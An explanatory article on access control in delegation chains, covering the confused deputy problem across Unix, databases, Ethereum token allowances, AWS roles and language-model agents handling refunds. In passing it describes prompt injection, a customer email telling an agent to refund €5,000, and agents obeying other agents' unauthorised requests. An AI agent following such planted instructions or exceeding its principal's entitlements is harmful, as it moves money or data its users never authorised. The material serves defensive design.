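# Immediate-caller access control and delegation through chains of software agents and tools

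## Who is asking when one program calls another

Access control determines whether a computer system carries out a request. Most systems identify who sent the request and then look up what that sender may do. This is straightforward when a person opens a file directly, but harder when one program acts for another, because the program that makes the final request may be working for somebody else. An immediate-caller check uses only the identity of the program that makes the final call. Other checks consider the person who started the chain of requests, or everyone along it. The problem dates from the shared computers of the timesharing era, and software agents built on language models have made it common.

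### The vocabulary of access control

A principal is a person, program or organisation to which a system can give permissions and attribute actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose terms are still in use, calls it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A resource is anything a principal tries to use, such as a file, a service or a bank account. Many resources have an access control list, which names the principals that may use the resource and often specifies what each may do.

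Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation grants that party the right to do something. In *From ABAC to ZBAC*, Karp, Haury and Davis (2009) divide access control into four parts and match each to a familiar step in Windows or Unix. Identification is creating a user's account. Authentication lets a running program prove that it runs on behalf of that user. Authorisation is adding the user to a file's access list. In the access decision, the system checks that list and allows or refuses the request. A credential is anything a requester presents as proof, such as a password, a certificate or a digital token.

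Authorisation usually happens long before the request. For example, an administrator might write an access list in March that the system applies in October to a situation nobody anticipated.

Even saving a file puts a program between the user and the operating system. When somebody presses Save in Microsoft Word, the request to write the file comes from Word, but the operating system checks whether the user may write to it. The check treats Word and its user as one party, although they are different. The software blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) uses this example to criticize the habit of starting from "who are you?", a question it calls "the first step on the road to perdition". This is a partisan view from an advocate of a rival design, but the example is fair.

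*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do to a resource directly, from authority, which is everything it can bring about, directly or through others. In the paper's example, Alice may read a Unix file of account information and Bob may not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies, Bob still has no permission to read it, but he has the authority to, and nobody has broken the system's rules.

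An administrator can read permissions off the access lists, but authority is harder to establish because it also depends on how Alice behaves. The lists alone show only the worst case, in which every program that can pass something on does so. If no path leads from the file to Bob, he cannot reach it. If a path exists, he might be able to, and only knowledge of the programs along the path can make the answer more precise. Miller and Shapiro complain that three decades of formal security research had mostly stopped at the worst case, as if every program were hostile, and so had overlooked programs whose purpose is to refuse. If Alice reliably declines to send copies, she protects the file from Bob as well as a missing entry on the access list does.

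### Agents and the tools they call

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly lets a language model choose an action, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. An orchestrator is an agent that breaks a task into parts and hands some of them to other agents, called sub-agents.

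The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which agents find and call tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how developers put their data behind MCP servers and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. In their July release notes, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A sample request in those notes calls a tool named "search" with the word "otters" and gives the client's name as "my-app", version 1.0. That name identifies an application, and no field in the sample identifies a user. MCP relies on a separate standard, OAuth, for the credentials that could link a request to a user.

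Agents separate roles that older software often combined. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who makes a request, the component that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may now be four distinct parties. Authenticating any one of them does not establish whether the request is allowed. For example, a service can know for certain which agent is calling without knowing whether that agent may perform this action for this user.

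### Dana's two refunds

Dana is a support clerk. Her company's rules entitle her to cause refunds of up to €100, but she has no account at the payments service that moves the money. When a customer deserves a refund, Dana asks an orchestrator agent, the orchestrator asks a finance agent, and the finance agent calls the payments service, where its own account allows payments of up to €10,000. The chain looks like this:

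Dana → orchestrator agent → finance agent → payments service

Dana is the originating principal because her request starts the chain. The finance agent is the immediate caller. Both agents are intermediaries, or deputies, which act on another's request but hold their own permissions. Dana sends two requests, one for €80 and one for €5,000. Her manager, Omar, does have an account at the payments service, with a limit of €10,000, and will make his own requests later.

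The company wants the service to pay the €80 and refuse the €5,000. An access list that names only the finance agent treats both requests the same, because the same caller sends both and both are under €10,000.

Defining what is wrong with the €5,000 refund takes care. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) proposes a test that counts an action as a violation when the agent is allowed to use a resource but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can access the personnel database and the employee cannot, so the test correctly flags the request. The test fails in Dana's case because she has no account at the payments service and so is not allowed to use it for any amount. It therefore flags the €80 refund as well as the €5,000 one.

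*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) comes closer by recording what the requester is entitled to cause, whether or not the requester could do it directly. In its example, a payment gateway moves a customer's money at the customer's request, although the customer has no direct access to the banking system. Dana's record, written *C*₀, contains refunds of up to €100, so it covers the €80 but not the €5,000, as the company wants. Gallo also distinguishes what a deputy does on its own account. If the finance agent writes to its own log while paying a refund, the agent is the origin of that action, and Dana's entitlements don't apply to it.

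The drawback of this improvement is that someone has to translate Dana's entitlement, a company rule about refunding customers, into terms the payments service can use, which are transfers between accounts. In practice, much of the difficulty lies in this translation. Gallo takes it as given and treats an over-generous translation as a policy mistake, which the model will not detect.

### What "trustless" means

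The payments service can act for Dana without holding any record of her. People call such an arrangement trustless, which is misleading. The word comes from the debate over blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central bank or registrar. Becker and Bodó's 2020 draft encyclopaedia entry, *Trust / trustless*, reports that some scholars held that the technology lets strangers coordinate without trusting one another, while others replied that it moves trust to the code, to new intermediaries or to whoever governs the system.

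The second description is accurate for delegation between programs. The payments service does not need to trust Dana because it relies on the finance agent to refuse her when she asks for too much. The €100 limit holds only if the finance agent has the rule, connects the request with Dana and applies the rule every time. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Dana has no permission at the payments service, and her authority there depends on how the finance agent behaves. Her authority is €100 if the agent enforces the limit, but €10,000 if it does whatever she asks.

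It may be unwise to trust agents built on language models in this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a permission can ask one that holds it, and the second agent mistakes the request for a properly authorized instruction. The same trick works on many processes that involve no AI, but according to the paper, language models are especially susceptible because their developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. A finance agent built on a language model would tend to treat the orchestrator's message as an order.

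### Whose credentials should count

Suppose the company has the payments service do the checking instead of relying on the finance agent's judgement. The service must choose whose credentials to check. If it checks the finance agent's, both refunds go through, and a clerk with a €100 limit has spent €5,000. If it checks Dana's, it refuses both, and a customer who is owed €80 doesn't get the money.

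Omar's case shows a different problem. He asks the same agents for an €80 refund, and they present his credentials to the payments service. Those credentials authorize payments of up to €10,000. If a finance agent misreads the amount, or an attacker takes it over, it can pay out €10,000 in Omar's name, and the service will not detect anything wrong.

Karp and colleagues call this problem transitive access, and it arises whenever one service calls a second to satisfy a request. If the first service, the intermediary, makes that call with its own credentials, the requester can get things done that only the intermediary is permitted to do. If it uses the requester's credentials instead, it can do anything the requester is permitted to do, including things the requester didn't want.

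Using both sets of credentials can give the wrong result, as Karp and colleagues warn: "in many cases, neither nor both is correct". If the service requires Dana and the finance agent each to have permission, the €80 refund fails, because Dana has none. If it accepts permission from either, the €5,000 refund goes through. For Omar, the two rules give the same result, because he and the finance agent may each pay up to €10,000. Neither rule limits the agents to the €80 he asked for.

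Giving Dana her own account at the payments service, with a limit of €100, would handle her two requests if the service checked her account as well as the finance agent's. But every clerk would then need an up-to-date account at every service that an agent might call on the clerk's behalf. Karp and colleagues describe what tends to happen when access depends on such accounts. Alice wants Bob to monitor one shared document, so she has to ask its owner, Carol, to set up an account for him. If Carol does so, the log records that Carol let Bob in but not that Alice was involved. If Carol is slow, Alice gives Bob her password, and Bob then has all of Alice's permissions while his name appears nowhere. Dana's own account also wouldn't protect her from the fault in Omar's case, because an agent carrying her credentials for a €20 refund could still pay €100.

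### What a decision can rest on

No standard yet settles the matter for AI agents. Booth and colleagues put the handling of "on behalf of" delegation to the public as an open question in February 2026. In November the project's website, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI its abbreviation for "super intelligence"), was still soliciting comments. The payments service, or a component placed in front of it, could base its decision on any of the following:

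- The immediate caller. The service looks up the finance agent and nobody else.
- The originating principal. The service looks up Dana, or Omar when the request is his, and disregards the agents in between.
- The whole chain. The service considers Dana, the orchestrator and the finance agent together, and needs a rule for combining what it finds. In a US Navy trial that Karp and colleagues discuss, the last service in a chain received statements about both the user and the service that had called it.
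- A permission sent with the request. Dana's side supplies a credential that stands for one narrow right, say a single refund of up to €100, and the agents pass it along. The service checks that the credential is genuine and covers the request, and has no need to look Dana up. Karp and colleagues favour this approach. An older relative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use.
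- Everyone who influenced the action. The service, or a monitor in front of it, also asks where the information behind the request came from.

The last of these includes people who never asked for anything. Suppose the orchestrator reads a customer's email while preparing Dana's €80 refund, and the email contains the sentence "refund this customer €5,000". A language model may follow that sentence as if Dana had written it, a failure that security researchers call prompt injection. The customer has no permission, has delegated nothing and is not in the chain from Dana to the payments service.

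Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of any agent system, one of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and one of where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. In their view, a sound decision requires checking both at the time of the call. The authority map shows that Dana may cause a refund of up to €100, and the content map shows that the €5,000 figure came from a customer's email.

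## Checking only the immediate caller

Programmers often build immediate-caller checks into their systems deliberately. Microsoft's *Trusted Subsystem*, a guide for developers, describes how this works for a web service between users and a database. A user sends the web service a request with their credentials. The web service authenticates the user and decides whether to proceed. If it proceeds, it sends the database a new request with its own credentials. The database authenticates the web service, checks whether it is allowed to make that request, and replies. The web service then writes its own reply to the user.

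The user's credentials go no further than the web service. The database receives only proof of who is calling and a description of the action. Likewise, for Dana's €80 refund, the payments service receives proof that the finance agent is calling and an instruction to pay a customer €80. It finds that the finance agent may pay up to €10,000, makes the payment and records that the finance agent paid €80. Written as a rule, the decision is:

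allow(*c*, *a*, *r*) if and only if (*c*, *a*, *r*) ∈ *P*

Here *c* is the immediate caller, *a* is the action (including any amount), *r* is the resource and *P* is the set of recorded permissions. The check does not include the originating principal. In a chain *o* → *d*₁ → … → *d*ₙ → *r*, the resource sets *c* to *d*ₙ. Replacing *o* or adding another agent in the middle does not change the result as long as *d*ₙ sends the same request.

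### Unix programs, service accounts and contracts

Unix has had a version of this rule since the 1970s. Unix gives every user a number and stores the owner's number with each file. *Protection of Data File Contents* (Ritchie, 1979), a patent filed in 1973, adds a set-user-ID bit to each program file. A program normally runs under the number of whoever started it, but if this bit is on, it runs under its owner's number until it finishes.

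In the patent's example, Ted is user 18 and Bob is user 33. Bob has a data file that only he may open and a program, with the bit on, that anybody may run. When Ted runs the program and it opens the file, the system compares the file's owner, 33, with the "effective" user ID, which is also 33, and allows the access. If Ted tried to open the file with an ordinary text editor, the effective ID would be 18 and the system would refuse.

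The system still keeps Ted's ID, 18, as the "real" user ID. Bob's program can read this ID, but the file check doesn't use it. Linux works much the same way today, according to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages. A process keeps its real ID when it starts a new program, and file checks use a separate ID that normally equals the effective one.

Web applications get the same result with a service account, which belongs to an application, not a person. In *Building Secure ASP.NET Applications*, Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2002) describe a database administrator who gives a human-resources application access to the database but gives individual employees none. The application checks each employee, and the database relies on that check. They report that most internet applications of the time worked this way, mainly because it let them serve large numbers of users. When every connection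 belongs to the same service account, an application can reuse an open database connection for the next user, which it couldn't do if the connection had been opened in one user's name.

On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, the check uses a value named `msg.sender`. Contracts can hold assets and call one another. *Units and Globally Available Variables*, a page in the manual for the contract language Solidity, defines `msg.sender` as the sender of the current call, so the value can change each time one contract calls another. If a user calls contract A and A calls contract B, `msg.sender` is the user when A runs and A when B runs. B could also read `tx.origin`, the account that started the whole transaction, but *Use of tx.origin for authorization*, a rule in Foundry's code-checking tool, warns developers not to base access decisions on it.

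### What the resource no longer needs to know

The most obvious benefit of checking only the immediate caller is that administrators have fewer access entries to maintain. Suppose a company has 1,000 users and 20 services, and every user needs every service. If each service checks users itself, administrators maintain 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 entries and add 20 more for each new employee. If all users go through one application, each of the 20 services lists only that application, and the application lists the 1,000 users. Administrators then maintain 1,020 entries and add one for each new employee.

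The saving is smaller when users have different rights, because the application must record who may do what. Meier and colleagues recommend grouping users into roles, such as manager and employee. With five roles, the application would need 1,000 entries to assign users to roles and up to 5 × 20 = 100 rules about what each role may do at each service. The services' own 20 entries bring the total to at most 1,120. Roles would also shorten the services' lists if the services checked users directly, but each service would then have to look up every user's role.

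An intermediary with broad permission can also offer a narrower service. Ritchie's motivating case was a file recording how much computer time each user had consumed. Users had a legitimate reason to see their own records but not other people's, and Unix permissions could only allow or forbid reading the entire file. With the set-user-ID bit, the file's owner could supply a program that opened the file, compared the real user ID with the record requested, and returned the record only if they matched. *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) explains that a game can keep its score file the same way. Players change the file by playing, but only the game's sponsor can edit it directly.

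Dana's €100 limit is a rule of this kind. The finance agent can apply it without anyone having to define "clerk" or "deserving customer" in the payments service.

People who have never met can also combine their programs. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) proposed Ethereum's standard interface for tokens, with the stated aim of letting other applications, from wallets to exchanges, reuse any token. A token here is a unit of a digital asset, not a credential. A programmer can write an exchange for existing tokens without the tokens' developers approving it or knowing about it. The token contract needs no list of the exchange's customers, and no new rule if the exchange later starts taking orders from another program.

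The requester may also gain some privacy. If the finance agent leaves Dana's name out of its call, the payments service cannot store it, leak it or build a profile of her. This benefit is weaker on Ethereum, where anyone can see which account started a transaction. Google Cloud warns in its guide to service accounts that attackers may also act through these accounts to hide their identity.

### An exchange spends a user's tokens

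Token transfers under the ERC-20 standard are a simple example of this check. Mina holds 1,000 tokens and wants to trade some of them on an exchange, which is also a contract. The token contract records her balance, so the exchange needs her permission to move any tokens. She calls the function `approve` to set an allowance, the maximum amount the exchange may withdraw. The exchange later calls `transferFrom` to collect the tokens. The table shows these steps as OpenZeppelin, a library of ready-made contract code, implements them.

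| Call | Caller seen by the receiving contract | Check | Allowance left | Mina's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina calls `approve` on the token contract, allowing the exchange 300 | Mina | None on the amount; Mina is setting an allowance on her own account | 300 | 1,000 |
| Mina asks the exchange to trade 120 | Mina | The exchange decides to debit its caller, Mina | 300 | 1,000 |
| The exchange calls `transferFrom` to move 120 from Mina to itself | The exchange | 120 is within the allowance of 300 and the balance of 1,000 | 180 | 880 |
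| The exchange later tries to move another 200 | The exchange | 200 exceeds the allowance of 180, so the call fails | 180 | 880 |

Mina's name appears in the third call as the account to debit, but the exchange put it there. The token contract checks that Mina once gave the exchange an allowance, but not that she asked for this transfer.

Suppose the exchange also has a carelessly written function that lets anyone name both the account to debit and the account to pay. Rex, a stranger to Mina, first calls the token contract directly to move 180 of her tokens to his own account. The contract rejects the call because the caller is Rex, and his allowance from Mina is zero. He then requests the same transfer through the exchange. Now the caller is the exchange, which has a remaining allowance of 180, so the contract transfers the tokens to Rex. The allowance falls to zero and Mina's balance to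 700. The exchange has become a confused deputy, an intermediary that used its own permission for someone not entitled to the result.

Vogelsteller and Buterin specify that `transferFrom` should fail unless the account's owner has "deliberately authorized the sender of the message". Mina had deliberately authorized the exchange, which was the sender.

Rex gains only 180 tokens because Mina set a limit, which many users don't do. OpenZeppelin's code treats the largest number it can store, 2²⁵⁶ − 1, as an unlimited allowance and never reduces it. If Mina had approved that amount, Rex could have taken all 880 tokens and any she received later, until she cancelled the approval.

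To fix the careless function, the exchange's programmer has to make it debit only its own caller. Foundry's *Arbitrary ERC20 send*, another rule in the same code checker, flags this mistake as high severity. It reports any `transferFrom` call that could debit an account other than the caller or the contract itself.

Attackers exploited a broader version of the flaw on 25 January 2026, in contracts belonging to SwapNet, a trading service. BlockSec's *$17M Closed-Source Smart Contract Exploit* (2026) explains that the contracts did too little to validate their inputs, so an outsider could choose what calls they made, including calls to `transferFrom`. The victims had reached SwapNet through the app Matcha Meta, whose *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* puts the loss at $13.43 million from 18 users. One of them lost about $13.34 million.

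All 18 had switched off a default setting and given SwapNet's contracts an unlimited allowance. According to Revoke.cash's *SwapNet Hack*, the default sent approvals through a separate contract that let a trading service use each one for a single trade. This protected users despite the fault in SwapNet's code, because it left no standing allowance for an attacker to spend.

### What the finance agent has to get right

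Like the token contract, the payments service checks only its immediate caller. Both of Dana's refunds pass that check, so the finance agent must refuse the larger one, and several parts of that job are easy to get wrong.

The finance agent has to establish that the request is Dana's. A set-user-ID program can easily identify the user who started it, because Unix supplies the real user ID and an ordinary user cannot change it. The finance agent, however, is called by the orchestrator. If it also checks only its immediate caller, it can tell that the orchestrator requested €5,000, but not that the request came from Dana. The request has to carry Dana's identity, and the finance agent needs a basis for trusting it.

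It also has to apply the limit to the right quantity. Mina's allowance runs down as the exchange spends it, so two withdrawals of 200 cannot both succeed against an allowance of 300. Dana's rule, as stated, caps each refund, so she could split the €5,000 into 50 refunds of €100, and an agent that checked each one separately would approve them all. If the company also wants a daily limit, the agent has to track the total refunded each day.

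The company's limit and the payments service's limit apply only to the amount, so an €80 refund to Dana's own bank account would pass both. Ritchie's 1977 paper describes an old Unix mail command with a similar weakness. The command ran with the powers of the "super-user", who can read any file, so that it could deliver mail into directories their owners had closed to other people. But it also used those powers to read the contents of a message, so anyone could mail themselves another user's private file.

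An intermediary that serves many people must also keep their work separate. *Trusted contexts and trusted connections*, in IBM's Db2 database documentation, warns that changes made by one user of a shared connection can affect the next user. It also notes that an application's account needs every permission that any of its users might require. An attacker who takes over that account can reach everything those permissions cover. Google Cloud observes that service accounts also tend to gain access over time, as developers add features and people forget to remove access the application no longer needs.

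Meier and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by having an application hold several service accounts, one for each role, and choose among them according to the user. The finance agent might use an account with a €100 limit for clerks and another with a €10,000 limit for managers. If it chose the clerks' account for Dana, the payments service would pay the €80 and refuse the €5,000, as the company wants. But the service would still check only its immediate caller, and the finance agent would still choose which account to use. An agent that mistook Dana for Omar would use the larger account, and an attacker who took over the agent could use both accounts.

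### What the log leaves out

After Dana's two refunds, the payments service's log shows that the finance agent paid €80 and then €5,000. The log contains nothing about Dana or the orchestrator, and a reader can't tell whether the finance agent was acting for anybody. IBM describes the same problem in databases, where the log may not distinguish what an application did for a user from what it did for itself.

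Google Cloud's audit log records the service account but not the application using it, so two applications that share an account may be impossible to tell apart. A service account key is a downloadable credential that works for anyone who has it, so if a program authenticates with one, there is no reliable way to tell who used it.

ERC-20's standard record of a transfer lists the account debited, the account credited and the amount, but not even the immediate caller. Rex's theft therefore appears as a transfer of 180 tokens from Mina to Rex, just as if she had sent them herself. An investigator has to examine the underlying transaction to find that Rex started it and that the exchange made the call.

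Outside a public blockchain, the missing information has to come from the intermediary. Google Cloud advises developers to have their application write its own log entry each time a user accesses a resource, and to match those entries with the audit log. Meier and colleagues describe the same method and add that the two machines' clocks must agree. As an alternative, they suggest having the application send the user's name to the database, which records it as ordinary data. The database can't verify the name, and the user can later deny having made the request. With either method, the evidence that Dana asked for €5,000 would come from the finance agent, and she could reply that the agent had made a mistake.

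## The confused deputy

The exchange that let Rex take Mina's tokens had an old fault. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named it after an incident about eleven years earlier, when a compiler destroyed the billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

### A compiler overwrites the bills

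A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also had the compiler record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. They gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write to STAT, and this license let it write to any file in SYSX.

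SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The compiler could also use the permissions of whoever ran it, which let it write debugging output to users' files. The operating system opened a file if either the user's permissions or the licence allowed it.

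### Why the obvious repairs fail

The compiler could have refused to write to any file outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused names in SYSX, but that directory didn't exist when programmers wrote the debugging code, and some users might be entitled to write there. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have had to change the compiler each time another sensitive file was added.

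Hardy insists that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and that it became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the licence for an unrelated purpose. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change would not have been obvious.

The operating system's rules were also hard to fix. Each clause that let programs open more files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a program that people used legitimately. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

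A narrower permission would not have been enough either. Suppose an access list had let the compiler write to STAT but to nothing else in SYSX. BILL would have been safe, but a user could have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem, and hints at this answer by reminding the reader that STAT needs protection too. The compiler needs permission to write to STAT to do its job, so taking permissions away can't remove the danger.

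Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose, before opening a file, whether to use its own licence or the user's permissions. The compiler could open STAT with its licence and the debugging file with the user's permissions, so a request for BILL would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy's team also found no obvious way to extend the call to permissions unrelated to files.

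Switching hats would also give the wrong result for Dana, because her permissions would block the €80 refund as well as the €5,000 one. The method suits debugging output because the user should be able to write to the file anyway, but many deputies exist to do things their users cannot do themselves.

### Two authorities and no way to choose

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and its programmers having no way to specify which one a request relied on. The programmers meant the compiler to use the licence for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but the operating system received the same kind of request in both cases. The licence was an example of ambient authority, permission that applies to whatever a program does without the program specifying which permission it is using or for whom.

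Hardy also objects that the system handled the name of a file separately from the permission to write to it. The user supplied the name BILL, the permission came from the licence, and nothing connected the two. Similarly, Rex supplied the names of the accounts in his theft, and the permission came from the exchange's allowance. For the €5,000 refund, the amount comes from Dana and the permission from the finance agent's account. Hardy's solution was the capability, which combines the name and the permission.

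### A definition that catches too much

Gallo puts the usual definition into symbols. Let Priv(*p*) be the set of privileges that a principal *p* holds, where a privilege (*o*, *r*) is an operation on a resource. A confused deputy occurs when a user *U* and a deputy *D* meet four conditions:

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends a request to *D*.
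4. As a consequence of the request, *D* carries out (*o*, *r*).

The compiler meets all four when it overwrites BILL, but Gallo's payment gateway also meets them whenever it makes a payment that a customer asked for. The compiler also meets them when it writes to STAT, because the user can't write there and the compiler does so only because the user ran it. Ritchie's computer game, with a score file that players cannot edit, would also count as a confused deputy every time somebody finished a game.

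*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* applies the same test to language-model agents, which is why it flagged Dana's €80 refund. The paper classes the attack as a failure of "source authorization", which it defines elsewhere as requiring instructions to come from an authenticated source. Checking that the source is authenticated would not catch the attack, because both Dana and the employee who asks for everyone's salary have logged in properly.

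### Authority to cause

Gallo's repair replaces the first condition with a test against *C*₀, the record of what the requester is entitled to cause. A deputy is an "open passthrough" (Gallo's more exact term for a confused deputy) if it applies its authority to a target that the request designated, does so because of that request, and (*o*, *r*) ∉ *C*₀.

The table compares the two definitions.

| Action | Could the requester do it directly? | Did the request designate the target? | Was the requester entitled to cause it? | Plain definition | Gallo's definition |
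|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler writes statistics to STAT | No | No | Not relevant | Attack | The deputy's own action |
| The compiler writes debugging output over BILL | No | Yes | No | Attack | Attack |
| A gateway makes a payment for a customer | No | Yes | Yes | Attack | Legitimate |
| The finance agent pays Dana's €80 refund | No | Yes | Yes | Attack | Legitimate |
| The finance agent pays Dana's €5,000 refund | No | Yes | No | Attack | Attack |

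The plain definition gives the same verdict in every row, while Gallo's separates Dana's two refunds as the company wants.

Gallo's model also helps in Omar's case, where a faulty agent used his credentials to pay out €10,000 when he had asked for €80. In the model, *C*₀ contains only what the requester selects for a particular request. If Omar selects one refund of €80, a payment of €10,000 falls outside *C*₀, even though he could have authorized it.

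The difficult part is distinguishing requested actions from the deputy's own. Gallo's definition of authority to cause, read alone, treats any action outside *C*₀ as the deputy's own, and *C*₀ doesn't limit the deputy's own actions. The €5,000 refund is outside *C*₀. It counts as an attack only because Dana's request caused it and designated the target, so some component has to establish those facts. Gallo acknowledges that an attacker might lead a deputy to treat a requested action as its own, and leaves preventing this to future work. This is close to what happened at Tymshare, where the compiler had a licence for its own record-keeping and used it to carry out a user's request.

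Gallo also proves that an immediate-caller check cannot enforce the distinction. If Dana and Omar each ask for a €5,000 refund to the same customer, the finance agent sends the payments service two identical calls, one of which should succeed and the other fail.

In the general version of the proof, no system can have all three of the following properties:

- Its access decisions ignore which request led to an action.
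- Its deputies hold permissions of their own alongside those that come with requests.
- Nobody can use a deputy to cause something they were not entitled to cause.

Gallo considers it impractical to give up the deputies' own permissions and unsafe to give up the last property, which leaves only the first to give up. A careful finance agent could still refuse Dana, but the payments service's check would add no further protection.

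### What an attacker can change

Rajani, Garg and Rezk define the problem by its effects in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They model a program as a series of commands, each run under a principal, with a gap where an attacker can insert code. Every storage location has an owner, and code may write to it only if the code's principal ranks at least as high as the owner.

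Suppose the attacker inserts some code, the program finishes, and a location *r* that the attacker wants to change ends up holding the value *v*. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker inserted, at least one of these conditions holds for each such location:

- **No control.** With any other attacker code, *r* would still have ended up holding *v*.
- **Direct write.** The attacker could have put *v* into *r* without the deputy's help.

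The attack is possible only if the attacker has some control over the value, and it needs a deputy only if the attacker can't write the value directly. The compiler example meets both conditions, because the user's source code affects what ends up in BILL and the user can't write to BILL directly.

This definition also covers attacks in which the attacker doesn't name the target. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a web server that copies a visitor's input into a fixed place in a protected database. The visitor chooses only the content, but that may be enough to do damage. Gallo's definition fits this case less easily because it requires the request to designate the target. Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker names the target, but not all attacks in which the attacker doesn't name it.

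The definition as it stands would rule out honest billing. The size of a user's source file can affect the charge for compiling it, so users legitimately influence what the compiler writes to BILL. The paper therefore lets a programmer "endorse" part of a program, marking it as deliberately acting on somebody else's behalf, and excludes that part from the test. If the programmer endorses the step that calculates the bill but not the step that writes the output file, the compiler still fails the test because of the output file.

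Endorsement marks an influence as intended but doesn't limit how large it can be. Dana's €80 refund changes a customer's balance that she couldn't change herself, so the finance agent fails the test unless its programmer endorses the payment step. Once the programmer does, the €5,000 refund passes too, because the test no longer covers that step. The €100 limit has to come from elsewhere, such as Gallo's *C*₀ or the finance agent's own code.

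Rajani and colleagues based their definition on information-flow integrity, an older and stricter property. Its standard form, non-interference, requires that nothing an attacker can write affects the final contents of anything the attacker cannot write. They proved that every program with this property is free of confused deputy attacks, but that not every program free of these attacks has the property.

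Their counterexample is a program that copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't, and gives attacker code no chance to run. The program passes the confused deputy test because that test keeps the starting data fixed and changes only the attacker's code. It fails the integrity test, which compares runs with different starting data, because a different starting value would have produced a different result.

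Enforcing information-flow integrity would therefore prevent all of these attacks, but it would also block some harmless programs. The weaker test can miss an attack if the attacker planted a value before the run began, because the test counts that value as part of the starting data and can still pass a program that copies it.

### One vendor with access to many cloud accounts

Cloud customers often let outside companies into their accounts, which can cause Hardy's problem on a larger scale. *The confused deputy problem*, a page in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, describes a fictional vendor called Example Corp that monitors spending for many customers. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that someone else can temporarily assume. The role's trust policy lists who may assume it, in this case Example Corp's account. When Example Corp asks to assume the role, AWS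 checks the trust policy and returns temporary credentials.

Suppose Dana's company hires Example Corp, and Rex signs up as another customer. The attack goes like this:

1. Dana's company creates a role that trusts Example Corp, and gives Example Corp the role's name.
2. Rex learns or guesses the name and enters it in his own Example Corp account, as if the role were his.
3. Rex asks for a report, and Example Corp asks AWS to let it assume the role.
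4. AWS confirms that the caller is Example Corp, as the trust policy requires, and returns credentials for the account of Dana's company.
5. Example Corp uses them to prepare the report and shows it to Rex.

AWS checked the immediate caller, and it was the right one. As with the compiler, the deputy used its own permission to act on a name the attacker supplied.

Rex may find the name easy to get. The security firm Praetorian reports in *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* (2020) that account numbers and role names often leak through documentation, code repositories and screenshots. An attacker who knows the account number can also use a publicly available tool to test guesses at the role name. Failed guesses appear in the attacker's logs, not the victim's.

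### The external ID

AWS's remedy is an extra value called the external ID. Example Corp assigns a different one to each customer, say 12345 to Dana's company and 67890 to Rex. Dana's company requires the external ID 12345 in its trust policy. Whenever Example Corp assumes a role, it sends the ID of the customer it is working for. If Rex submits the company's role name again, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS refuses. Rex can't change the ID that Example Corp sends for him or the trust policy of Dana's company.

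With *c* as the caller and *e* as the external ID, the rule becomes:

allow(*c*, *role*, *e*) if and only if *c* ∈ trusted(*role*) and *e* = id(*role*)

The decision now depends on both the vendor's identity and who the vendor is working for. Gallo's proof shows that this kind of information about a request's origin is necessary.

The external ID doesn't have to be secret, and NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS' AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) gives a short proof. If the vendor assumed the company's role on Rex's behalf, then either the vendor mistook Rex for the company, or the two customers had the same ID, or the IDs differed and AWS accepted the wrong one. A vendor that authenticates its customers and gives each a unique ID rules out the first two, and AWS's check rules out the third.

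The proof no longer works if customers choose their own IDs, because Rex could then enter 12345 himself if he learned it. The ID is hard to keep secret because the trust policy stores it in plain text and AWS's logs record it. Praetorian nevertheless advises vendors to guard the ID like a private key, as a second line of defence. AWS says that the ID is not a secret, but also suggests choosing one that only the vendor and the customer know.

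### What the vendor still has to do

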